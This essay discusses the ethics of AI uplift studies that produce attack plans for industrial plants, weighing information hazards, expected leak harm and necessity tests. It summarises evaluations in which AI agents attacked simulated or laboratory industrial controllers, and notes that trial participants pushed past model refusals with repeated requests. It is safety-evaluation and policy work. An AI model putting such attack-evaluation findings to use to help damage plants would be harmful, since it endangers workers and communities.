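# Ethics of studies that produce attack plans for industrial plants: information hazards and recruitment

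## What these studies do and what they leave behind

Some AI safety studies test whether AI helps people plan cyberattacks that would physically damage an industrial plant, such as a waterworks or a food factory. Typically, some participants use an AI model and others use only a search engine. Each participant writes an attack plan, which describes how an attacker would cause damage at a given plant, and experts score the plans without knowing who had the AI. If the AI group's plans are clearly better, the model has made a dangerous task easier, and its developer has reason to add safeguards or delay its release.

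A participant who does the task well produces a usable attack plan, the kind of document the researchers worry about, and someone then has to keep it secure. Judging the plan requires people who know how industrial plants operate, and many of them work for the companies at risk.

### Why damaging attacks have been rare

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that run physical processes such as water treatment or power generation. It starts pumps, opens valves and keeps temperatures within limits. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of this work. Greig explains in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026) that the energy, water and agricultural industries use PLCs to control pumps and monitor processes.

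Intruders get into industrial organisations' systems fairly often but seldom break anything. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* draws on a survey by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. The few that reached the machinery differed mainly in whether the attacker understood it. At one food producer, an intruder knew enough about the process to destroy equipment, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Malware written for water plants did nothing because a programming error shut it down. Its developers had finished the code that spreads it but had written little of the code meant to cause damage.

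Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but working out which command would do lasting harm at a particular plant takes engineering knowledge that people usually gain by working in the industry. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, says that some techniques from office networks may carry over to OT, but that using them effectively still requires an understanding of the process, its safety constraints and the particular site. The studies therefore use plant-specific plans, which are tied to the layout, equipment and process of one real or invented facility, because a generic plan would leave out the knowledge that has been scarce.

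Ignorance is only part of the explanation. Some attackers who could have learned the engineering probably never saw a reason to. The Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington says in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that organised criminals typically want money and have little interest in causing physical harm.

Still, the knowledge barrier is falling. Security experts told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that the expertise and effort needed to attack OT have often discouraged hackers, and that AI is changing this. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran several of them through a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI later reported that a version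 of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both this exercise and a longer one on a simulated company network. In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen published results from an isolated OT laboratory with physical equipment. Townsend reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios there and needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of a network to the industrial controls.

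There is less evidence from real intrusions. Help Net Security describes an attacker who broke into the office network of a city water utility while looking for data to steal. The attacker's AI model identified a gateway to the industrial side and explained why it mattered. The attempt to log in failed, and the security company Dragos found no sign that the intruder ever saw anything behind the gateway. Help Net Security concludes that the model supplied exactly the knowledge whose absence has kept such attacks rare. That is somewhat overstated, since recognising a gateway on a network map takes much less knowledge than working out how a treatment process fails. But the attacker had not known about the gateway, and the model did direct the intrusion towards the plant.

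On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers in the United States. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial facilities. The agencies wrote that AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to develop working tools of this kind. They judged that the attackers were doing reconnaissance and developing capabilities, probably to prepare for later disruption.

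The expertise the agencies had in mind was mainly skill in writing attack software, which is different from knowledge of the process. But they also reported that the attackers were using their access to learn about the systems they had reached. Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that sells OT security testing, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". Frenos published its own study of AI attack planning two months later.

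### From recruitment to comparison

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with AI and without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. They interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies or were running them. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of which were randomised trials. The median study had 110 participants, and seven studies looked at whether AI could help somebody do serious harm.

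*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, is the fullest published example of an uplift study built on attack plans. It sets out each stage of a study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a study of industrial plants would need much the same stages.

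Before recruiting, researchers decide which attackers the participants will stand in for. Gupta and colleagues wanted people with a little scientific training, so for most weapon types they required at least one relevant college course and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. They reasoned that complete beginners could not act on a model's advice and experts would not need it. More than 2,000 people registered, and vetting left 527 usable "red teams", the paper's name for the participants who played the attacker. The choice is harder for a plant study, because capable hackers and water treatment engineers may know nothing about each other's fields.

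Next the researchers randomly assign participants to groups, so that the groups should differ, on average, only in whether they have the AI. Gupta and colleagues used three groups and tried to balance them for earlier experience with language models. The first group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model the next day. The second planned without the model and went home. The third had the model from the start.

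Every participant then needs the same target, because otherwise the graders could not tell a better planner from someone who had picked an easier target. In a plant study, a dossier describes the site, its process, its equipment and its network. Gupta and colleagues had no plant to describe, so they fixed a target, a budget and a one-page profile of an imaginary attacker.

Participants wrote their plans for six hours on the first day and four on the second. They filled in a structured online form with one part for each phase of the attack. The groups without the model used an ordinary search engine. Facilitators checked that each plan was complete and removed remarks that would have revealed the use of AI.

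Subject-matter experts then grade the plans without knowing which were written with AI. Otherwise, an expert who expects AI to help might find the AI plans more convincing. In the Amazon study, two technical experts and two operational experts (people with backgrounds in areas such as terrorism research, intelligence or policing) scored each plan. They rated, among other things, how accurate and complete each phase was and how likely the attacker was to succeed. Another grader joined when a pair disagreed by at least three points on an 11-point scale or 30 percentage points on an estimated probability.

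The last step is arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues measured two effects:

- Generative uplift is the average score of people who had the model from the start, minus the average score of everyone who planned without it on the first day.
- Revisionist uplift is the average score of the first group's revised plans, minus the average score of the same people's original plans.

The researchers counted the uplift as material only if a difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, after correction for multiple comparisons, and was at least 10 per cent of the scale, or about one point out of ten. Both kinds of uplift had to meet both conditions. The size requirement is sensible, since a large enough study will find statistically significant differences that are too small to matter.

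Hacking exercises need much less grading. In a "capture the flag" challenge, participants prove success by retrieving a hidden piece of text from the target computer, and software can check it. Nobody is going to carry out a plan to damage a plant, so experts have to judge whether it would work. They need detail to do this, so vague plans would be much harder to score, though safer to keep.

### What remains afterwards

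When the participants have gone home, a plant study would still hold the following:

- the plant dossier, which describes a facility's layout, equipment and process before anybody has written a word about attacking it;
- the attack plans themselves, including early drafts and any sample plan (Gupta and colleagues gave participants a completed one beforehand to show how much detail they wanted);
- transcripts of the conversations between participants and the model, which can contain explanations that the participant never copied into the plan;
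- graders' comments;
- the scores;
- whatever the participants, facilitators and graders remember.

These studies can produce a lot of material. The group sizes in the Amazon study imply about 700 plans, counting revised versions, and so at least 2,800 sets of expert scores. Gupta and colleagues also recorded 6,829 conversations with the model, containing 27,766 prompts and responses. Participants typed their plans into a shared online workspace, and the organisers then uploaded them to another platform for grading, so even a carefully run study ends up with text in several systems.

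Graders' comments deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because a grader who explains why a plan would fail has written part of the correction. Gupta and colleagues seem to have anticipated this. They told graders that the researchers neither needed nor wanted the missing details, and that flaws should be reflected only in the scores. But the researchers can't tell from a score alone whether the grader understood the plan.

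The published comparison requires only the scores, not the plans. A leaked copy of the plans could help a real attacker, and scores stored with them would show which plans to read first. Deleting the files does not erase what participants remember, which matters more when they are engineers who will return to work in a plant.

### Three studies from 2026

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 participants challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges formed three complete attack chains, in which each task led to the next. Half the participants had AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and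 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them start more than finish. Safeguards also hindered the participants with AI, half of whom met refusals. Of those, 40 per cent needed three or more follow-up requests.

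RAND superseded this result within a month of publishing it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than 20 dollars in total. Participants in the original trial had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. The May figures therefore come from people using chatbots that were already out of date, and they offer little reassurance about what a novice could do now.

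The trial has a more basic gap for industrial plants, because RAND studied general hacking and did not examine physical damage. A participant could have completed every chain without learning anything about plant equipment such as pumps.

The Amazon study, published in July 2026, did ask for plans to cause physical harm. Its 527 red teams worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 67 experts graded the plans. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The chemical plans showed some operational gain in revised plans but no technical gain, and the biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. The experts nevertheless judged the model's instructions to be at expert level or better in 19 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the weapon type, so good instructions evidently did not lead directly to good plans.

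Amazon then added training data and content filters to address the problems the study had found. Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer crossed their thresholds in a retest. This is the best argument for running such studies, because the plans led to a specific change in a product before its wider release.

Most of the plans were also not very good. For plans written with AI, the more pessimistic of the two expert panels estimated the average chance of delivering the weapon or material at from 7 per cent (biological) to 23 per cent (radiological). Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these are opinions about plans nobody tried. An average of 7 per cent could also include a few plans that were much better than the rest, and those are the ones that need guarding.

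None of the Amazon plans concerned an industrial plant. The study's design can be used for plants, but there is little reason to expect any of its four results to hold for a refinery or a waterworks, because how much a model helped depended heavily on the weapon type even within the study.

Frenos ran the study closest to this subject, without human participants. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. The models received information about potential targets and had to plan the steps to a set objective. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan.

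Three models succeeded in about 90 per cent of their attempts, and the others did far worse. Three of these, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in between 17.9 and 31.9 per cent. Among models whose weights anyone can download, the strongest foreign one reached 36.2 per cent and the strongest American one 5.2 per cent. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers had used a relatively simple setup and that a better one might have improved the results.

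These numbers are hard to interpret. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot connect the 90 per cent to any product or explain why supposedly frontier models did so much worse. Sabin does not report how Frenos decided that a plan had succeeded, and the figure depends heavily on that criterion. Frenos also sells security testing to the operators whom such findings alarm. The result may still be right, and it fits what Booz Allen saw in its laboratory, but the 90 per cent figure is weak evidence by itself.

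The larger limitation is that Frenos tested no people, with or without AI. A model's success rate measures what the model can do, but not how much it adds to what a person with a search engine could do on the same target. Testing only models avoids teaching participants attack plans, but it still produces plans. If the 2,520 attempts were split roughly evenly across the ten models, the three best models wrote nearly 700 successful plans in total, about as many plans as all the participants in the Amazon study wrote, successful or not.

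### Human studies of specific plants

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study that randomly assigned people to write attack plans for a specific industrial plant with or without AI. RAND, Amazon and Frenos have each covered part of this design. RAND randomised participants and studied cyberattacks, Amazon used written plans and blind graders, and Frenos used industrial targets.

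Unpublished studies may well exist. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in interviews, three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Those interviews took place in mid-2025, before most of the events described above. Published studies also often omit details of their methods for safety reasons. A team planning the first plant study would therefore have trouble finding out how others had handled the attack plans, and might repeat work that someone has already done but not published.

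## When an attack plan is an information hazard

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An attack plan that nobody outside the study has seen still fits this definition because it might leak. Bostrom's closest example is from military research. In his example, a country develops a new weapon, spies obtain the design, and the country later faces that weapon in war.

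Most participants in a plant study will probably get something wrong, and a plan that would not work is not an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information. But even a failed attack could disrupt a plant, because industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected commands, as Sabin notes. Researchers therefore have some reason to guard flawed plans too, though much less than working ones.

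Four of Bostrom's categories fit the materials that a plant study leaves behind:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The plant dossier is the clearest case, and a detailed attack plan is another.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable reader can work those out. The insight behind a good attack plan may fit into one sentence, which a participant can remember and a grader can write in a comment.
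- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something dangerous, even if it is already known. Expert scores do this, and so would a published ranking of the types of plant that participants found easiest.
- A template hazard comes from giving people something to imitate. Bostrom has in mind things like a firm's way of organising its work or a bad role model. The nearest equivalent here is the sample plan.

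The template hazard is probably the least serious of these. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a public policy paper, describes the general stages of an industrial attack, so a blank form with one part for each stage would teach an attacker little. Idea hazards are harder to manage because deleting files does not remove them. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. A paper reporting that novices planned a convincing attack on a certain type of plant would therefore carry some hazard even if every plan stayed secret.

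### What makes one plan worse than another

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) classes information as highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. This test works just as well for industrial plants.

By that test, specific plans are generally worse than general ones, because a plan tied to one real plant contains information that is hard to find. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two federal mapping agencies asked RAND whether public maps and images could help terrorists. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, distinguished the information an attacker needs to choose a target from the information needed to plan the attack. They found that information for choosing a target was abundant, while information for planning the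 attack, such as a site's internal layout and current security practices, was scarce because it is not normally public.

The plan also has to be correct. Cary and Cebul describe a 2017 attack on an oil and gas plant in the Middle East in which faulty malware caused a short shutdown instead of physical damage. If capable attackers make such mistakes, a plan that an expert has checked is much more useful to them than a first draft.

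A plan's completeness is harder to judge, and its length doesn't reliably show it. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. A long plan that covers all the easy stages could therefore be less dangerous than a single paragraph explaining how the process would fail.

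The more specific a plan is to one plant, the less transferable it usually is, meaning the less likely it is to work at another. According to Cary and Cebul, a company that makes the same product in two factories may have very different control systems in each, which makes an attack hard to repeat. The most dangerous plan would be specific to equipment that many plants share. Cary and Cebul also cite a market report in which ten companies held 67 per cent of the factory automation market in 2019. The 2017 attack targeted a safety device used at 18,000 other locations, although the malware would have needed changes to work there.

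Finally, a correct attack plan may stay correct for years, because some plants are very hard to change. A software company can often fix a flaw with an update, but a weakness in how a process was built may last until somebody rebuilds it. Sabin reports that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing and upgrading their systems can interrupt services people depend on.

### The expected harm from 120 plans

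A simple formula shows how these properties combine:

Added expected harm = L × A × S × D

- L is the chance that the plans leak.
- A is the chance that leaked plans reach someone willing and able to attack the plant.
- S is the rise in that attacker's chance of success.
- D is the damage that a successful attack would do.

Suppose researchers keep 120 attack plans for one medium-sized food factory. All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance of a leak is 0.2 per cent a year and the factory will keep its present equipment for ten years, so L is about 2 per cent. A is 5 per cent and D is $200 million. An attacker without the plans would succeed 5 per cent of the time. Six of the plans are good enough to raise this to 45 per cent, and the other 114 make no difference.

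A thief who cannot tell good plans from bad ones has to pick at random. The chance of picking a good one is 6 in 120, or 5 per cent. A good plan adds 40 percentage points, so the average rise, S, is 2 points:

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.02 × $200 million = $4,000

Now suppose the thief also gets the experts' scores and takes the plan with the highest one. Graders make mistakes, so say that this plan has a 75 per cent chance of being one of the good six. S is now 30 points:

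0.02 × 0.05 × 0.30 × $200 million = $60,000

The scores have made the same leak 15 times as harmful, although they contain no engineering. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker faces a "vast search task" in finding the best one. With the scores, an attacker can skip much of that search. They would help most if the thief knew little about industrial plants, and less if the thief were an experienced process engineer, who could read the plans and find the good ones.

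The totals are unreliable because nobody has good estimates of L or A. The comparison is more reliable because L, A and D are the same in both calculations, so the factor of 15 depends only on how many plans are good and how well the graders can spot them. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding whether to store scores with plans than for deciding whether a study is safe.

The factors also affect each other. A laptop lost on a train will probably never put the plans in an attacker's hands, but theft by a hostile intelligence service does so immediately. Bostrom uses the term "knowing-too-much hazard" for the risk that possessing information makes someone a target, and a study known to hold good plans could attract thieves who would use them. A plan that explains the engineering also makes some people "able" who were not able before, so A should include everyone who has the other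 things an attack requires.

An expected harm of $60,000, which may sound tolerable for a study that could improve the safety of a widely used model, represents a 3 in 10,000 chance of a $200 million loss. That loss would fall mainly on the factory, its workers and its neighbours, who would probably never have heard of the study. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

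### Harmless facts, assembled

Participants in an uplift study generally work from public sources, or from a model trained largely on public text. It is tempting to conclude that nothing they write can be dangerous. The argument against this goes as follows:

1. Each fact in the plan is public and gives an attacker little help by itself.
2. Planning an attack requires many such facts, and they have to fit together.
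3. Finding the facts, checking them and fitting them together takes time and skill that some attackers lack.
4. A finished plan does this work for anyone who holds it.
5. The plan can therefore raise an attacker's chance of success even though it contains no secrets.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, a claim about attackers that may be true of only some of them. The conclusion is only that assembling public facts can be harmful, which is true of some documents but plainly false of most, including textbooks and road atlases.

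Sean Gorman's doctoral research at George Mason University in Virginia is a good test case. He mapped the fibre-optic network of the United States and the businesses that relied on it. *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* (Blumenfeld, 2003) reported that he had used public, unclassified material from the internet. George Mason University (2003) later said that he had also bought data from firms. Richard Clarke, who had until recently been the White House's head of cyberterrorism, told Blumenfeld that Gorman should hand in the dissertation, get his grade and then burn it. An official at the Department of Homeland Security called the project "a cookbook of how to exploit the vulnerabilities of our nation's infrastructure".

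The best evidence for the third premise is how technology chiefs from the country's largest financial companies reacted to the map. Gorman, who had been working on the subject since 1997, showed it to them with his research partner, Laurie Schintler. According to the head of the group's technology association, they were amazed and concerned to see how much their systems depended on one another. They had far better access to the facts than any terrorist, but they had not put them together.

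It is less clear that the map would have helped an attacker. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told the radio programme On the Media that a terrorist would not need a dissertation to find a vulnerability, because vulnerabilities are everywhere. His argument is reasonable for choosing a target, and the RAND study reached much the same view a year later. But Aftergood also said he would accept government suppression of detailed instructions for making biological weapons. A good attack plan for a factory seems closer to those instructions than to a map.

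Gorman and Schintler agreed with officials on what was too sensitive to publish. Rappaport writes in *On the Map* that Gorman assured the department he could publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive information in a separate report. The arrangement was largely voluntary. Aftergood explained that the government could not classify privately produced research unless it concerned nuclear weapons. Gorman received his doctorate in 2004 and two years later founded a mapping company, with the department as one of its main clients.

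*InterTubes* (2015), by another team, Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, similarly mapped the country's long-distance fibre-optic network from companies' own maps and public records. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Internet Atlas maps the physical internet to enhance security*, Barford calls the core of the wider mapping project "grunt work", which supports the third premise. This time the Department of Homeland Security helped distribute the data, making the map available through a protected repository, according to Route Fifty's *Internet map shines a light on capacity and security* (2015). One reviewer doubted that much about risk could be learned from the map without other kinds of data, and an attacker would presumably have had the same difficulty.

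### The milk paper

A 2005 paper on the milk supply is closer to an attack plan. In it, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into American milk. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper in late May, but Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the journal to hold it back. CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds* reports that he called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and objected to how much detail it gave about potentially vulnerable parts of the supply.

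The journal already had a rule for such cases. Under the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003), an editor who concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits should have it changed or not publish it. The Academy met government officials, considered the objections and published the paper online on 28 June. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that the Academy made no substantive changes.

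Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, gave several reasons in an editorial. He found that any information important to a terrorist was already available on the web. He also thought that open analysis of terrorism could make the country safer. The government had told the Academy that pasteurisation had improved since 2001, so the danger might be smaller than Wein and Liu had estimated. But many of the guidelines for protecting food were voluntary, and Alberts hoped that public attention would help raise compliance to 100 per cent.

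The first reason is the weakest because it addresses the facts one at a time, while Simonson objected to a detailed description of a whole system. The paper obviously contained something new, or a leading journal would have had little reason to publish it. The other reasons are better. Wein and Liu wrote their paper to change policy. According to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*, they argued that voluntary guidelines did not match the severity of the threat and that the government should act more decisively. Readers could not judge that argument without seeing the analysis.

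The dairy industry thought the paper was both dangerous and wrong. In the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association writes that the industry had been working on the scenario with the Food and Drug Administration since 2002. He says that pasteurisation would destroy nearly all of the toxin, and that Wein had relied on research into other foods. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since a plan that wouldn't work is not much use to a terrorist. Detlefsen admits that the relevant studies of milk were not public, so secrecy may have helped cause the error he complains about.

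Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist, argued in the same volume that terrorists would find it much harder to obtain and use the toxin than Wein had assumed. If he was right, the paper about the milk supply gave them little help with the hardest part of an attack. A good attack plan for an industrial plant would help more, because the hardest part of attacking a plant is often understanding its process.

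The Academy's case for publishing does not apply to attack plans, because readers of an uplift study need only the comparison of scores, whereas Wein and Liu's readers needed the model to assess the policy.

### Could attackers find it all anyway?

People who defend publication often reply that attackers could find the information themselves, and sometimes this is a very good objection. Baker and colleagues examined 629 federal datasets that seemed likely to describe critical sites. Fewer than 6 per cent looked useful to an attacker, fewer than 1 per cent were both useful and hard to replace from other sources, and none was essential to one. Hiding most of that material would have inconvenienced boaters and emergency planners for almost no gain in security.

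But the objection has limits. In the same study, Baker and colleagues thought that attackers who needed details for planning would turn to sources such as trade journals, direct observation and people familiar with that type of facility. A plant study may recruit people with this knowledge and ask them to write it down. What they write can be much more useful to an attacker than anything in a federal map collection, and harder to find elsewhere.

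Attackers also differ in skill. Lewis and colleagues point out that easily discovered information is fairly safe to share if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, who probably have it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, sharing it may help some who couldn't have found it themselves. Detlefsen makes a cruder version of this point when he warns about copycat crimes. The research he quotes suggests that publicity mostly affects how people commit crimes, rather than whether they want to. That is still a reason to worry about publishing an attack plan, because it would give people a method.

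So the objection holds when the attacker could have produced an equally good plan with little effort, which a public source for every sentence does not prove. To rely on it, researchers would have to show that someone with the skills of the attackers they worry about could write such a plan in a reasonable time. The group without AI provides some evidence. If several of its members wrote excellent plans in a day with a search engine, the stored plans would help an attacker less than they appear to.

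### Do defenders need the plans?

The other objection is that secrecy leaves plants unprotected. Michael Vatis, the first director of the National Infrastructure Protection Center, told Blumenfeld that he did not think "security through obscurity" was a winning strategy, although he worried about the time between exposing a weakness and fixing it. Wein told Check that publishing vulnerabilities helps the public put pressure on policy-makers who are slow to act.

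Secrecy can hinder defenders. Lewis and colleagues describe the 2013 discovery of an apparently new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not stop. The discoverers withheld its genetic sequence, so fewer laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original finding about the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

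Defenders can use information that isn't public. After Gorman's private presentation, the financial companies decided to hold a joint exercise with the telecommunications industry that simulated a cyberattack and a bombing. A plant's operator would need to know which part of the process was weak and how to protect it. The operator would rarely need 120 attack plans, most of them mediocre, and no other reader would need them at all.

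Private warnings sometimes fail. Months before his paper was due to appear, Wein met with the dairy industry and with officials from the health department, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security. A health official asked for a copy. Wein sent one, heard nothing and assumed there was no problem. The government objected only when publication was close.

The objection also failed to keep the subject quiet. Wein described the scenario in the *New York Times* a few days later, and Detlefsen says the story eventually appeared in more than 500 newspapers. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues raise the same concern about secrecy imposed late. Researchers planning a plant study can avoid much of this by deciding what to publish before anyone writes an attack plan.

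### When public models can write the plans

A stolen plan would help a thief less if a publicly available model could write good plans for industrial plants on request. In the invented example, suppose that the model raises an attacker's chance of success without the stolen plans from 5 to 35 per cent. A good stolen plan still brings that chance to 45 per cent, so it adds 10 points instead of 40. With the scores, the average rise falls from 30 points to 7.5, and the added expected harm falls from $60,000 to $15,000.

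The factory is now in much more danger whether or not the study leaks. The added harm may not fall, because if the same models help with the other parts of an attack, more people will be able to carry one out. If A rises from 5 to 20 per cent, the added expected harm returns to $60,000.

It is hard to say how close this situation is. The best models in the Frenos tests usually succeeded, but the best downloadable one succeeded only about a third of the time. Scores could also stay useful for longer than plans, because someone who can generate a thousand plans in an afternoon still has to work out which would succeed at the plant. Experts have already done that for the stolen plans. Once models can grade plans reliably, the scores will lose most of their value too.

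A model can know a great deal about water treatment but lack data about a real site, such as what a particular waterworks installed last year. Frenos gave its models information about the targets before asking for plans. Attackers have to get this information somehow. Cary and Cebul report that past attackers stayed inside target networks for as long as seven months before acting, which gives defenders time to notice them. In 2014, one piece of information-gathering malware was reportedly discovered after it accidentally set off an emergency shutdown.

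AI may shorten this work. Paul Shaver, who leads operational technology at the security company Armadin, told Sabin that AI agents can already do reconnaissance without necessarily triggering alerts. But an agent would still have to get into the plant's network, while a thief could read a stolen dossier anywhere. Better models also make the dossier more useful, because the thief no longer needs to understand it. If researchers delete the attack plans for a real plant but keep the dossier, anyone who steals it can ask a model to write new plans.

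## Whether a less hazardous study could answer the question

Researchers can avoid much of this hazard by choosing a study that produces no complete attack plans. They can justify a more hazardous study only if it passes a necessity test, which has two conditions:

1. The result could change a decision.
2. No safer design would give that result.

To meet the first condition, the decision-maker has to say beforehand what they would do after each possible result. For example, if a developer would add the same safeguards whether or not AI clearly improved people's plans, the study cannot affect that decision. Meeting the condition isn't sufficient, because the expected harm from a leak could still outweigh the value of a better decision.

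The second condition requires a comparison with actual alternatives. Researchers have four main designs to choose from, in roughly rising order of hazard:

- A model answers questions about industrial equipment and processes.
- A model or a person attempts isolated parts of an attack.
- AI agents, which are models that can run commands and react to the results, attack a simulated plant.
- People write full attack plans with and without AI.

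### Questions and isolated tasks

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on digital substations, where networked computers switch and protect parts of the power grid. Of the 81 tasks, 30 were questions about equipment configuration files and 30 were about recordings of network traffic. The other 21 required the model to act on emulated equipment. Software checked the answers and the final state of the equipment, so the study needed no expert graders.

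OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored highest overall, at 86.4 per cent, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano scored lowest, at 43.3 per cent. The models were much better at reading files than at operating equipment. With only general-purpose tools, GPT-5.1 scored 95.7 per cent on the file questions and 60.1 per cent on the live tasks. Qwen3.5, a downloadable model, scored 80.5 and 25.5 per cent.

Questions about simple facts, such as the number of devices in a file, take little work to write and produce almost no dangerous information. But they mostly test whether a model can read engineering documents. A model could count every protective device in a substation without knowing what would happen if one failed. Questions about how a process fails would be more relevant but also more hazardous, because someone would have to write an answer key describing the failures.

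A model that scores low because it can't read a plant's documents probably can't help a novice attack the plant, but this is uncertain because better software written by someone else can raise the same model's score. When Keppler and colleagues gave the models specialised tools for substation equipment, Qwen3.5's score on the live tasks rose from 25.5 to 82.4 per cent.

Researchers could give people isolated parts of an attack, similar to the live tasks in CritBench. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks. This would make a study shorter, and no participant would produce a whole plan. But for an industrial plant, the bottleneck is often understanding the process, which is also the most hazardous part to write down. Splitting up the plan makes the study much safer only if researchers leave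 this part out or test it on an invented process.

It is also hard to infer from tests of separate stages how many people could complete a whole attack. Suppose an attack has five stages, and 80 per cent of novices with AI pass each stage when researchers test it separately. Those scores are consistent with very different completion rates. About 33 per cent of novices would complete the attack if success at each stage were independent of success at the others, 80 per cent would if the same people passed every stage, and none would if each novice failed exactly one stage.

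### AI agents in simulated plants

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring physical harm. They connected four commercial controllers to computer simulations of four small industrial processes. Each agent started with network access to a controller, a description of the process and a harmful physical state to bring about. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and what to change. It had an hour, or 100 actions, and succeeded only if the simulated process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

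Five models each attempted all 16 combinations of controller and process three times, and 75 of the 240 attempts (31.3 per cent) succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts. It succeeded at least once with every combination, but all three times with only nine. The other models each succeeded in between 5 and 15 of their 48 attempts. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so safeguards may partly explain some of the low scores.

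Testing tasks in isolation can give misleading results. In 137 runs, the agent changed something that mattered to the process, but in 62 of those it could not bring about and maintain the harmful state. A study that tested only for such a change would have reported nearly twice as many successes. A more detailed view of what the process was doing also raised the number of successes from 38 to 57 in 90 matched pairs of runs.

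Booz Allen's October 2026 test covered more of the route into a plant. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated laboratory that stood in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. Booz Allen gave the models the network ranges to explore, but no engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models met all eight objectives, the last of which was to find the arm, take control of it and move it. A person had to approve each physical action first. According to Pogorelec, the models mostly made moves a skilled engineer could have made, but one run did work that used to take several specialists days.

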